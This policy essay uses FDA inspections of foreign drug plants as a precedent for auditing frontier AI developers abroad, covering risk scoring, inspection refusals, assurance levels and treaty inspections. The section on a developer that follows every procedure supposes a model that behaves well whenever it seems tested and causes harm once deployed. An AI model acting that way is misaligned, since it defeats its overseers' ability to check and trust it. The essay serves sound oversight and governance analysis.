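# FDA inspections of foreign drug factories as a precedent for auditing AI developers abroad

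## How the United States inspects drug factories abroad

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety and effectiveness of drugs sold in the United States, wherever they are made. A plant in Hyderabad must meet the same legal requirements as one in New Jersey, and FDA investigators visit both. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the FDA's foreign inspections since 1998. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), 58 percent of the establishments registered to make drugs for the American market were overseas in September 2023. The record of these inspections, including the failures, is a precedent for any government that wants to check the safety practices of an artificial intelligence (AI) company in another country.

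### Why a regulator visits the factory

A patient cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a tablet is safe or will work. Laboratory tests can show this, but they destroy the tablets, so a company can test only a sample. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a hundred is defective and the defects are scattered at random, a sample of 100 will contain no defective tablets about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If the rate is one in a thousand, the batch contains 2,000 defective tablets, and the sample will miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. Tests at the border also cannot reliably show whether a factory followed FDA rules, according to GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Denigan-Macauley 2019, *Drug Safety*).

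The FDA therefore regulates how drugs are made as well as the drugs themselves. Its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules are legally binding and cover how companies must make drugs, test them and keep records. Manufacturers must obtain suitable raw materials, set up sound operating procedures, investigate deviations and maintain reliable laboratories. The regulation, in the eCFR (the official online code of federal rules), also requires continuing GMP training, frequent enough that staff stay familiar with the requirements. Within these limits, each company chooses its own methods. The rules are minimum requirements, and what satisfies them changes over time, so equipment that was the best available 10 or 20 years ago may no longer be adequate.

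A drug from a plant that breaks these rules is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA can ask a court to seize such drugs, or to order the company to stop its violations, without direct evidence of a defect and before anyone falls ill. In the meantime, it usually advises patients to keep taking the medicine, because stopping could seriously harm them.

FDA investigators make three main kinds of visit. Before the agency approves a new brand-name or generic drug, an investigator may make a preapproval inspection to check that the data in the company's application are authentic and that the plant can make the product as described. The FDA may skip this visit if the plant has a satisfactory record with a similar or more complex product. A surveillance inspection is a routine visit to a plant whose drugs are already on the market, and it covers the plant's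 general controls more than any one drug. A for-cause inspection follows a specific warning sign, such as a run of complaints or a manufacturer's own report of trouble, or checks on a plant the FDA has already acted against.

### A surveillance inspection from start to finish

Surveillance inspections begin with a catalog of the sites subject to inspection. Drug makers that supply the American market must register every year, and the FDA's drug center (the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research) compiles the catalog from the register and other databases. In 2008 the agency did not know how many foreign plants it was supposed to inspect, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). Some registered companies had gone out of business. Others made nothing for the United States and had registered because foreign customers could mistake registration for FDA approval. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018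 (federal fiscal years run from October to September), about 40 percent of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office were for plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection. Local staff then began to telephone every new Chinese registrant, and the share fell below 10 percent in fiscal 2019.

The opposite error, leaving out a plant that should be on the list, is harder to correct. A Chinese plant may sell an active ingredient to a German company, which ships the finished over-the-counter drug to the United States. The Chinese plant is subject to inspection, but if it never registered, it won't be on the list. FDA officials told GAO they believe the number of such plants is substantial.

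Next comes the ranking. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), a staff manual that the agency has since revised, sets out what goes into each site's risk score:

- the type of site, and the time since its last surveillance visit
- its compliance history, and since a 2022 law also that of its country or region
- the findings of foreign regulators whose inspections the FDA recognizes
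- the number of patients exposed to its products
- hazard signals such as recalls and reports of side effects
- the inherent risk of the product, for example whether it must be sterile

The FDA chooses plants for routine inspection partly by score. For fiscal 2020, the catalog held about 4,200 plants, and the FDA estimated that it could carry out 1,500 surveillance inspections. It first set aside 450 of these for plants that it had never visited for surveillance or had not visited in five years, whatever their scores. The other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest scores, and about 2,700 plants waited for a later year. Staff who plan the trips may also change the order to visit nearby plants on one trip. The drug center takes plants off the routine list if they are under an import alert (a notice that lets border staff detain a company's goods) or received the worst grade at their last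 inspection. The FDA decides on return visits to plants with the worst grade as part of enforcement.

Investigators based in the United States conduct most foreign inspections, traveling for about three weeks at a time with visits scheduled back to back. Historically, most of them worked alone, and the plants generally knew they were coming. Slides from the FDA (2023) divide a plant into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labeling, and laboratory control. The investigator always examines the quality system and at least two others, so a routine visit can leave up to three unexamined.

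Investigators find both crude and subtle problems. Denigan-Macauley described an Indian plant where staff kept using raw material after an investigator pointed out a live moth floating in it. A plant in Turkey that made penicillin alongside other drugs had repeatedly detected penicillin outside the area set aside for it. Even a trace of penicillin in another medicine can kill an allergic patient.

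If FDA investigators see conditions that may break the law, they end the visit by giving the company a list of them, called a Form 483. They read out each item and discuss it with senior management. According to the FDA, the form is neither a complete list of everything wrong at the plant nor the agency's final decision that a violation occurred. Investigators list only what they saw and leave out anything whose significance is still in doubt. The company may respond with a plan of corrections. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the FDA recommends responding within 15 business days and may ignore a later response when it grades the visit.

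The investigator then writes a full report and proposes one of three grades. "No action indicated" means the investigator found no significant problems. "Voluntary action indicated" means the investigator found problems but the FDA leaves the company to correct them. The worst grade, "official action indicated", is for problems serious enough to warrant regulatory action. Reviewers in the inspection office and, for the worst grade, in the drug center can change the proposed grade. GAO found that from fiscal 2018 through 2020, reviewers downgraded 137 (41 percent) of the 336 foreign surveillance and for-cause inspections for which investigators had recommended official action. The inspection office analyzed its own changes to foreign grades in fiscal 2019 and 2020. It attributed 54 percent of them to corrections the company had made or proposed, and another 23 percent to a lack of evidence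 that the problem concerned drugs for the American market or affected quality and patients.

A downgrade can be reasonable when a plant has already fixed the problem, such as faulty ventilation. But when the plant has only proposed a repair, a milder grade makes it less likely that the FDA will return soon to check that the work was done.

Over the same three years, inspectors found problems in 66 percent of all foreign inspections and 64 percent of domestic ones. About 11 percent of each group received the worst grade. Results varied by country, however, with serious problems more frequent in China and India than in the United States or the other countries the FDA visited most. Domestic inspections also differed from foreign ones in that American plants rarely had any warning.

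If the FDA gives a factory the worst grade, it may send the company a warning letter. The letter lists the laws and regulations the company has violated and warns that enforcement may follow unless it corrects the violations promptly. For a foreign plant, the letter may add that the FDA could refuse the plant's drugs at the border or recommend against approving any new drug whose application lists the plant. The agency sent 105 warning letters to drug manufacturing sites in fiscal 2024, the most in five years (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic*).

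### The size of the program

The figures below, from GAO, combine all three kinds of inspection.

| | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Inspections, fiscal 2021 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | Establishments subject to inspection, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 |
| All foreign | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 |
| Domestic | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 |
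| Total | 1,671 | 365 | 1,065 | 4,743 |

In fiscal 2023 the FDA made roughly 22 inspections for every 100 establishments, both in the United States and abroad. The rate was about 36 per 100 in India and 18 per 100 in China. These ratios are only a rough guide to the chance of a visit, because one plant can receive several in a year. They also leave out plants for which the FDA accepted a European regulator's report instead of making its own visit, as mutual recognition agreements allow.

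The number of inspections has since risen. The FDA carried out 972 surveillance and for-cause inspections in fiscal 2024, up from 766 the year before, Eglovitch reports. These counts exclude preapproval inspections, so they are not a continuation of the table. More than 62 percent of the 2024 inspections were at foreign sites, a record. The agency inspected 34 percent of the Indian sites in its catalog and 28 percent of the Chinese sites, compared with 24 percent of the U.S. sites.

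### How the program grew

The law long required the FDA to inspect domestic plants every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. Investigators went abroad mainly when a company wanted a new drug approved. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (1998) found that routine surveillance made up only 20 percent of foreign inspections in fiscal 1995, and that four to five years passed between visits to plants in China and India. The FDA acknowledged that most foreign manufacturers might never receive a routine visit. In fiscal 1996 the agency took, on average, almost four times as long as its own standard allowed to send a warning letter to a foreign plant with serious deficiencies. One Indian manufacturer that could not adequately test its product for impurities kept exporting, and the FDA took nearly two years to notice its own inaction.

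Ten years later, little had changed. In early 2008, American patients died after receiving contaminated heparin, a common blood thinner. The FDA learned that the doses came from a Chinese plant it had never inspected, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008). GAO estimated that year that the FDA was inspecting about 8 percent of the foreign plants subject to inspection, and only 13 percent of its foreign visits were purely for surveillance, compared with 85 percent of its domestic ones.

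Starting in 2008, the FDA opened offices in China, India, Europe and Latin America, and it stationed drug investigators in China and India. In 2012 Congress abolished the two-year rule for domestic plants and told the agency to inspect all foreign and domestic plants on a schedule based on risk. The FDA had ranked plants by risk since fiscal 2005, but the old rule had kept much of its staff busy inspecting American factories. From 2014 the agency used fees paid by makers of generic drugs to hire more investigators. Denigan-Macauley testified that it expected each of them to inspect 9 to 12 foreign plants a year, compared with 3 to 6 for other experienced staff.

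Foreign inspections rose from 625 in fiscal 2012 to 1,035 in fiscal 2016, and in fiscal 2015 they outnumbered domestic ones for the first time. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2016) reported that the FDA still had no record of inspecting 33 percent of foreign establishments, or almost 1,000 plants, down from 64 percent in 2010. By November 2019, more than twenty years after GAO first described the problem, the agency had either inspected all of these plants or determined that they were not subject to inspection. By then the total number of foreign inspections was falling, partly because the FDA had too few investigators.

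In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the FDA postponed all inspections except those it considered critical to its mission. It made three foreign inspections between then and October 1, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years. Normal operations resumed at home in July 2021 and began to resume abroad in March 2022, but the FDA still made 36 percent fewer inspections in total in fiscal 2023 than in 2019. The postponements also pushed more plants toward the five-year limit, at which an inspection becomes mandatory whatever the risk score, and this left fewer inspections for the plants that the FDA considered riskiest. In fiscal 2024 the agency planned shorter inspections at some low-risk plants to work through the backlog.

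### AI developers and their users abroad

The nearest counterpart to a drug manufacturer is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. The leading ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and France has Mistral. Which developers count as overseas depends on the regulator's country, so Chinese developers are overseas for Washington and American ones are overseas for Brussels or Delhi. Foreign users can reach a model through an app or website such as ChatGPT. The model then runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and only the questions and answers cross the border. Businesses more often pay to connect their own software to the model.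 Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

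## What an inspector would check at an AI developer

People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean the government should approve each powerful model before its developer can release it. The FDA approves new drugs before sale, and it separately inspects the factories that make them. Before approving a drug, the agency decides, mainly from trials on patients, whether the drug as designed is safe and works. Its factory inspectors check whether the company makes the drug properly and keeps reliable records.

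A country can adopt inspection and review before sale separately, and in the United States inspection came first. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that a 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove drugs already on the market, but not block new ones. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In 1962, it also required proof that new drugs work.

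### What the "FDA for AI" literature concludes

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's system for new drugs "approval regulation". A regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling the product. The testing requirement and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Companies test more thoroughly because they cannot sell without the results, and those with more products on the way have good reason to stay in the regulator's favor.

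This works for drugs because a drug is a definite thing, regulators know who makes it and can see that trials take place, and doctors know from long experience what can go wrong. Trials can measure familiar dangers such as liver damage. Frontier AI does not yet fit these conditions well. Customers can retrain or modify a model after release, so it is hard to decide when it has become a new product. There are also no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle, alongside the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development. They think better testing methods and experience with lighter rules could eventually overcome both.

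They mention factory inspection only in passing, as one of the things drug regulators do. They worry that AI companies could move to countries with laxer rules. They believe common international requirements matter far more for AI than for drugs because harm from a model could spread widely, but they do not discuss sending inspectors abroad.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others. Many of them answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether AI needs its own FDA, although the group did not seek a consensus. The institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, regards approval before sale as the FDA's strongest power, because that is when companies most need something from the agency. It thinks approval would suit particular applications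 of AI better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The report describes the FDA's audits of factories at home and abroad, and its import alerts after failed inspections, but does not apply either to AI developers overseas.

The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favorable to approval. Based on published research and interviews with 20 experts, it recommends requiring regulators' approval before general-purpose models are sold, with outside audits as part of the process. Its main example is how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices. It says the FDA can inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems "at will". That is too strong for foreign plants, where FDA staff have no legal authority to demand entry, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections*.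 The institute deliberately leaves out oversight across borders, but suggests countries could build it later by recognizing one another's approvals and restricting trade.

More recent proposals still concentrate on the product. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors seriously considering approval for frontier models once governments have done the groundwork. In *Check Before Launch*, published by the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants mandatory vetting for any company that seeks to release a frontier model in the United States. This would include foreign companies, but Sexton does not propose visits to developers abroad. At the time, developers could choose whether to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body whose $15 million budget Sexton considers too small for systematic checks.

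Writers who want inspectors to cross borders tend to use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under international agreements, as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections of data centers as a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. To protect trade secrets, it suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring. The FDA's experience is more useful to a country that wants to act without a treaty, because the FDA relies mainly on control of its own market, while IAEA inspectors depend on the agreement of the governments they inspect. None of these works uses the FDA's foreign inspections as a model for AI, so the argument that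 follows is new.

### The argument from precedent

The drug inspections support similar inspections of AI developers abroad only if four things are true:

1. An importing country can make entry to the developer's premises a condition of selling there.
2. A visit reveals things that the company's papers and its finished product do not.
3. The regulator can visit often enough, with people skilled enough to recognize a problem.
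4. A company that fails or refuses an inspection pays a price it cannot escape.

All four conditions must hold. If a country cannot make entry a condition of sale, a developer can turn inspectors away and keep its customers. If inspectors learn nothing new from a visit, the regulator would do better to spend its money on testing models. If visits are rare or inspectors are unskilled, they will miss most problems, and if a company can ignore the result, it has little reason to fix anything. A condition can also be only partly met. In 2008 the FDA could block products from a foreign plant that failed inspection, but it inspected so few plants that most had little reason to expect a visit.

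An FDA investigator finds violations by comparing a plant with the GMP rules. To find violations at an AI developer, an inspector would need something to examine and rules to compare it with.

### What there is to examine

An inspector could check many things at an AI developer, though few of them are visible on a tour of the building. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors could check whether a developer runs only authorized code, whether it carries out its evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and safeguards properly, and how seriously its staff take safety and security.

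The most detailed account comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to compare their practices with relevant standards. Several of them work at organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the kind of work they recommend. Their proposals suggest the following checks:

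- **Security of the weights.** The weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company may protect its public service well and leave the storage of the weights exposed.
- **Evaluation records.** An auditor can repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described or reported only the flattering results.
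- **Incident logs.** These include reports of past failures and of concerns that staff passed up to management.
- **Release decisions.** Checklists and records of meetings can show whether the company followed its own procedure, and interviews can show whether managers pressed safety staff to approve a model early.
- **Internal use.** Staff may use models that the public never sees, or give a model wider permissions than customers can.
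- **Computing records.** If a company cannot account for its use of computing power, it may have trained a model that it did not disclose.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead. A developer may control its best-known product carefully and neglect a version made for one customer. After passing an audit, it may also relax a filter or let the model use a new tool, and either change can make the system more dangerous even if the weights stay the same. An audit may therefore be out of date within days or weeks. The FDA can go five years between routine visits to some drug plants, but an AI regulator that did so would be relying on a report about products that no longer existed. Brundage and colleagues would combine a thorough review once or twice a year with extra checks after major releases or incidents, and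 with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

A developer could also conceal its riskiest work from inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists the possibility that a company hides code or completes a model in an organization that never registered as an AI developer. The FDA has a similar problem with foreign ingredient makers that never register.

### Written standards in late 2026

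AI has no equivalent to GMP, but it has several partial substitutes, starting with the safety policies that the leading developers write for themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide much of what goes in it. New York has passed a related law, the RAISE Act. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

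In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues assessed how fully these texts covered four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. All the texts fully covered information security. The European code also fully covered misuse and unintended behavior, which the company policies and the two state laws covered only in part. The state laws left out social harms.

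Congress has not filled the gap. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have the government license private auditors to verify developers' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that developers would pay their own auditors, and that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The bill had not become law by early December, and the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

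With standards like these, an inspector can often check only whether a developer has kept its own promises. GMP also lets companies choose their methods, but the regulations set what those methods must achieve. When developers set the goals too, one with vague promises can pass more easily than one with demanding promises. A government would have further difficulty inspecting foreign developers, because each might be following its own policy or another country's law.

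A regulator could require developers to limit who can copy a model's weights, keep evaluation records that nobody can quietly alter, and report incidents by a deadline. Other industries have long experience with rules like these. A rule for training a model to behave safely is much harder to write, because researchers do not yet know a method that reliably works.

Regulation might help produce the missing knowledge. The AI Now Institute argues that much of the knowledge of how drugs work exists because the FDA made companies do the research and document it. On this view, governments could start by requiring good records and add technical requirements as they learn. Inspectors could enforce the record-keeping from the beginning, but they would have little basis for judging whether a developer's safety methods were good enough until the technical requirements were in place.

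### Four levels of assurance

Even with a clear standard, an auditor's conclusion depends on how much the auditor could see and how far they had to trust the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The table gives their descriptions of the levels, with their rough estimates of cost and readiness from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Cost and readiness |
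|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of a model, some internal documents | Testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that only sophisticated tests bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, computing records, interviews with staff | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; skilled fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
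| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | The company made no secret training run above an agreed size | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; surprise visits, independent teams, physical tests of chips | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

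At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and also checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, practice was mostly below these levels. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and few looked at how the company made decisions. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

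An ordinary FDA surveillance inspection is much shorter than an AAL-2 audit but works similarly. The investigator sees the plant and its records directly, examines a selection of its systems, and has to assume the rest are like them. This works well for finding carelessness but poorly for finding a well-planned fraud.

Trust matters more when the developer is abroad. Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes are very high, even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very skeptical party who is convinced that a company would exploit any chance to deceive. The American and Chinese governments might well take that view of each other's developers. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, including checks on a possible agreement between the two countries. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, and their dates for the two highest levels assumed large investments soon.

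Surprise visits, however, could begin before the rest of AAL-4 is in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable by governments now, although it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The FDA has long visited American drug plants without warning, and it has done so without the advanced technology that AAL-4 requires. A surprise visit to an AI developer would give the company less time to prepare a deception, though it would not rule one out.

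Brundage and colleagues designed the four levels for companies that keep their weights private, and they say that only part of their framework applies to open-weight models, such as those from most of the leading Chinese developers. An American inspector could still examine how such a company tested a model before publishing its weights, but not how everyone who downloaded it uses it.

### A developer that follows every procedure

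Suppose a developer does everything an inspector could ask, including guarding its weights, running every test it promised, recording every incident and letting its safety staff delay a release. Nobody at the company knows that the model learned during training to behave well whenever it seems to be under test, so there is no trace of this in the records or interviews, and the inspector finds nothing wrong. The model then causes serious harm once customers give it control of real computer systems.

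Carpenter and Ezell mention the worry that training could produce a model of this kind. Brundage and colleagues also accept that an AAL-3 audit, with full access to the company, could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended.

Drug inspections have the same limit. Thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects around 1960 in countries that had approved it. A factory inspection would not have revealed the danger, even if every tablet had been made perfectly. The FDA's review before sale protected American patients, because the agency refused to approve the drug. GMP inspections are meant to ensure that the millionth tablet is the same as the ones that passed the trials.

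AI developers hardly have that problem, because a computer can copy a model's weights exactly. A related problem is that the product customers use may have different filters or tools from the version the company tested, which an auditor can check. But much of the danger arises earlier, while the company is training the model and deciding whether the tests are good enough. The closest FDA equivalent is therefore the preapproval inspection. Checking a company's data is useful there because other FDA staff then use the data to decide whether the drug is safe enough to sell. Without a similar decision about the model, an AI inspector could confirm that the test results were genuine but leave open whether they were good enough.

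Inspection can still expose a company that skips tests, hides incidents or misleads the public about its safeguards. An AI law could penalize bad practice even if no harm has resulted, as the drug law on adulteration does. A visit is much less likely to uncover a danger that the developer has not discovered. To find such a danger, someone would have to devise a better test of the model or learn from an accident, and complete, honest records would make both easier.

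## The right to enter a site in another country

An inspector needs access to read a developer's incident logs or repeat its tests. In the inspector's own country, the law can compel a company to grant it. Abroad, both the company and the host government must agree to the visit. The inspector's own legal authority still matters there, because it determines the consequences of a refusal for the company.

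### The American rules

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 374* allows an FDA official who shows credentials and gives written notice to the person in charge to enter, at reasonable times, any establishment that makes or holds drugs for interstate commerce. In a drug factory, the official may examine all records, processes, controls and facilities that bear on whether the drugs break the law. The company may withhold financial data, prices, most sales figures and most personnel data. It may also withhold research data, except for certain drug data, such as results it must report to the FDA about a new drug.

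If an American company keeps inspectors out, the FDA can ask a court for a warrant. An American warrant has no force in India or China, so in 2012 Congress gave the agency a different remedy. Under the 2012 rule, a drug is legally adulterated if the factory's owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses entry (FDA, *Import Alert 66-79*, 2026). The FDA needs no evidence about the drug or the factory. It can then refuse to admit the drug to the United States under *21 U.S.C. § 381*, which requires only that the drug appear adulterated.

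Under the 2012 rule, a refusal is enough by itself, so the FDA doesn't have to prove anything about a building it has never entered. *FDA Warns Chinese Drug Testing Facility for Refusing Inspection* (Brennan, 2019) describes the agency making an older style of argument, that a refusal "combined with other evidence" suggests insanitary conditions. The rule also removes a perverse incentive. If companies lost less by refusing an inspection than by failing one, those with the worst factories would do best to refuse.

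The same 2012 law let the FDA demand a drug maker's records "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection", at the company's expense. The agency must describe the records it wants and explain why. It may rely on them instead of a routine visit, but it keeps the right to visit. According to GAO, the FDA used this power before the pandemic for establishments including 10 that it would not routinely inspect because of travel warnings.

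### How companies refuse

Some companies openly refuse inspections. The FDA planned to inspect the Shanghai Institute of Pharmaceutical Industry, a laboratory that tested ingredients for several generic drugs, from November 29 to December 4, 2018. Brennan reports that the institute told the FDA's China office in writing that it would not allow the visit. The agency sent a warning letter the following August. Earlier, another Chinese company threw three FDA inspectors out of its plant, according to *Chinese Company Refuses GMP Inspection and Gets an Import Alert*.

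Other companies let inspectors in but restrict what they can see. *Serious Violations of GMP and Obstruction to an Inspection* recounts that inspectors at Beijing Taiyang Pharmaceutical Industry saw drums with the company's label through a warehouse window, but staff would not let them into the warehouse and gave no plausible reason. Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA warns Chinese drugmaker for refusing access during inspection*, describes a manufacturer in Tianjin that limited access to its plant and records and restricted photography. The word "limits" in the 2012 rule covers such conduct. Without it, a company could show inspectors only part of a site and claim to have cooperated.

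The penalty can last for years. Beijing Shunxin Meihua Bio-technical refused an inspection in 2014, and border staff have been able to detain its drugs since July 22 of that year. It was still on the FDA's list in May 2026, as was Beijing Taiyang, whose entry dates from April 2016. A company generally stays on the list until the FDA completes an inspection. A report from a private inspector can help the agency decide which company to visit first, but it does not replace the visit.

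So the threat has not gotten inspectors into every factory. The companies FDA lists include a spice company in Anhui, a distillery in Ontario and a cosmetics maker in Brazil. Drug sales to Americans were probably a sideline for companies like these, leaving them little to lose. A large manufacturer of generic drugs with mostly American customers would have much more reason to admit inspectors.

### Refusing to send records

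FDA can request records from a foreign factory without arranging visas, flights or interpreters, but it still depends on the company to answer. *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), an FDA warning letter, describes in detail a company that did not. In July 2023 this Chinese maker of over-the-counter drugs told FDA staff that it had not shipped drugs to the United States for several years and had no plans to do so. It registered again in June 2025, and shipments resumed the next month.

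The FDA first asked for records on January 20, 2026, and again on February 4. The manufacturer's American agent requested an extension to March 5. The FDA offered February 17 and heard nothing more. On March 2 it sent a written request, and the shipping company confirmed delivery, but the manufacturer did not reply. The FDA put all the manufacturer's drugs under an import alert on June 3, about eleven months after shipments had resumed. In the letter, the FDA wrote that "we have no indication of the level of quality assurance" for these drugs.

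Similar refusals continued into the autumn. In November 2026, RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported in *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* that three Chinese makers of active ingredients had received warning letters. Two had refused requests for records, which they could have met without admitting any foreign officials to their premises, and the third had failed to oversee quality properly.

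FDA can also act against companies that answer its records requests. FDA's *Tianjin Kilo Pharmaceutical Sci Tech Co Ltd* (2026) describes significant violations that the agency found in records a Chinese ingredient maker sent after a request in July 2025. The agency declared the ingredients adulterated based on those records. The case shows that an inspector can learn a lot from a distance when a company cooperates, and why a company with bad records might prefer not to answer. Records also contain only what somebody wrote down, and a company can leave things out.

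### What the host government can block

The 2012 rule, the FDA's strongest threat, penalizes refusal by a factory's owner, operator or agent. Its wording does not cover obstruction by the host state, so a factory does not break the rule if its government denies the inspector a visa.

FDA officials told GAO that pandemic travel restrictions, a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed a trial comparing surprise inspections with announced ones. By May 2024 the agency had begun 114 inspections under the trial in India but only 28 in China. The FDA also had to send two investigators on each surprise visit for their safety, which delayed the trial too.

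China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security or interests, even if they are not formal state secrets. Drug inspectors routinely copy documents and may not know which ones an official will later consider sensitive. FDA officials told GAO that posts in China were hard to fill partly because staff worried about arbitrary enforcement of local and national security laws. In April 2024 the State Department was advising Americans to avoid travel to China because of serious risks to safety and security.

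The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2024) asked the FDA whether an inspector had ever been "detained, arrested, or otherwise prevented from completing an inspection" in China, and what the agency would do if that happened. It also asked how inspections could continue under China's expanded national security law. The committee first asked these questions in July 2023 and repeated them in June 2024 because they were still outstanding. Its letter does not name any inspector who had been detained, arrested or stopped. But a vague law can reduce inspections even if nobody enforces it, because inspectors may decline a posting without knowing of any arrest.

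Chinese authorities still let FDA inspectors in for 90 visits in fiscal 2023. A government that refused all FDA inspections would put its exporters at risk, because the FDA could withhold approval of new drugs from plants it could not inspect. Since March 2020, the FDA has also recognized inspections that European regulators conduct outside Europe, including in China and India, according to GAO. If the Chinese government admitted Europeans more readily than Americans, the FDA could still learn something about a Chinese plant.

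### Market access or a treaty

A government could apply the drug rule to AI with few changes. It could let a foreign developer sell access to its models only if the developer admits auditors and answers requests for records. A developer that delayed, denied or limited an audit would lose the right to sell, whatever the quality of its models. One country could do this without waiting for others to agree on a standard.

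Requests for records should work better for AI than for drugs, because much of the evidence is digital and an auditor can read it without visiting the site. Since December 2022, the inspection statute has explicitly let FDA officials use the electronic systems in which companies and their contractors hold data from drug studies. With similar access, an AI auditor could search a developer's system directly instead of relying on files the developer selects. But the developer's government could forbid the developer to give foreigners this access, just as it could refuse them visas.

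Under a treaty, governments would agree first, and each would then require its own companies to admit inspectors. The treaty could also settle visas and protection from arrest before inspectors travel. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out a detailed proposal of this kind, called "Whole-Lab Inspection". It is meant to enforce an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, for example by restricting the use of AI to design better AI.

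Under the proposal, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies and data centers. They would question employees and examine equipment. They could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and computing records, and AI agents would help them search this material for violations. To find projects hidden elsewhere, the two governments would count the chips made and sold by the main suppliers and compare the total with the computing power declared for known projects. They would also check satellite images and electricity use.

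AI Frontiers argues that inspecting AI companies needs no new technology, because they already record most of what inspectors would want to see. It cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in data centers and a shared data center that both sides had checked. The shared center could process secret information and reveal only whether a country had kept to the agreement.

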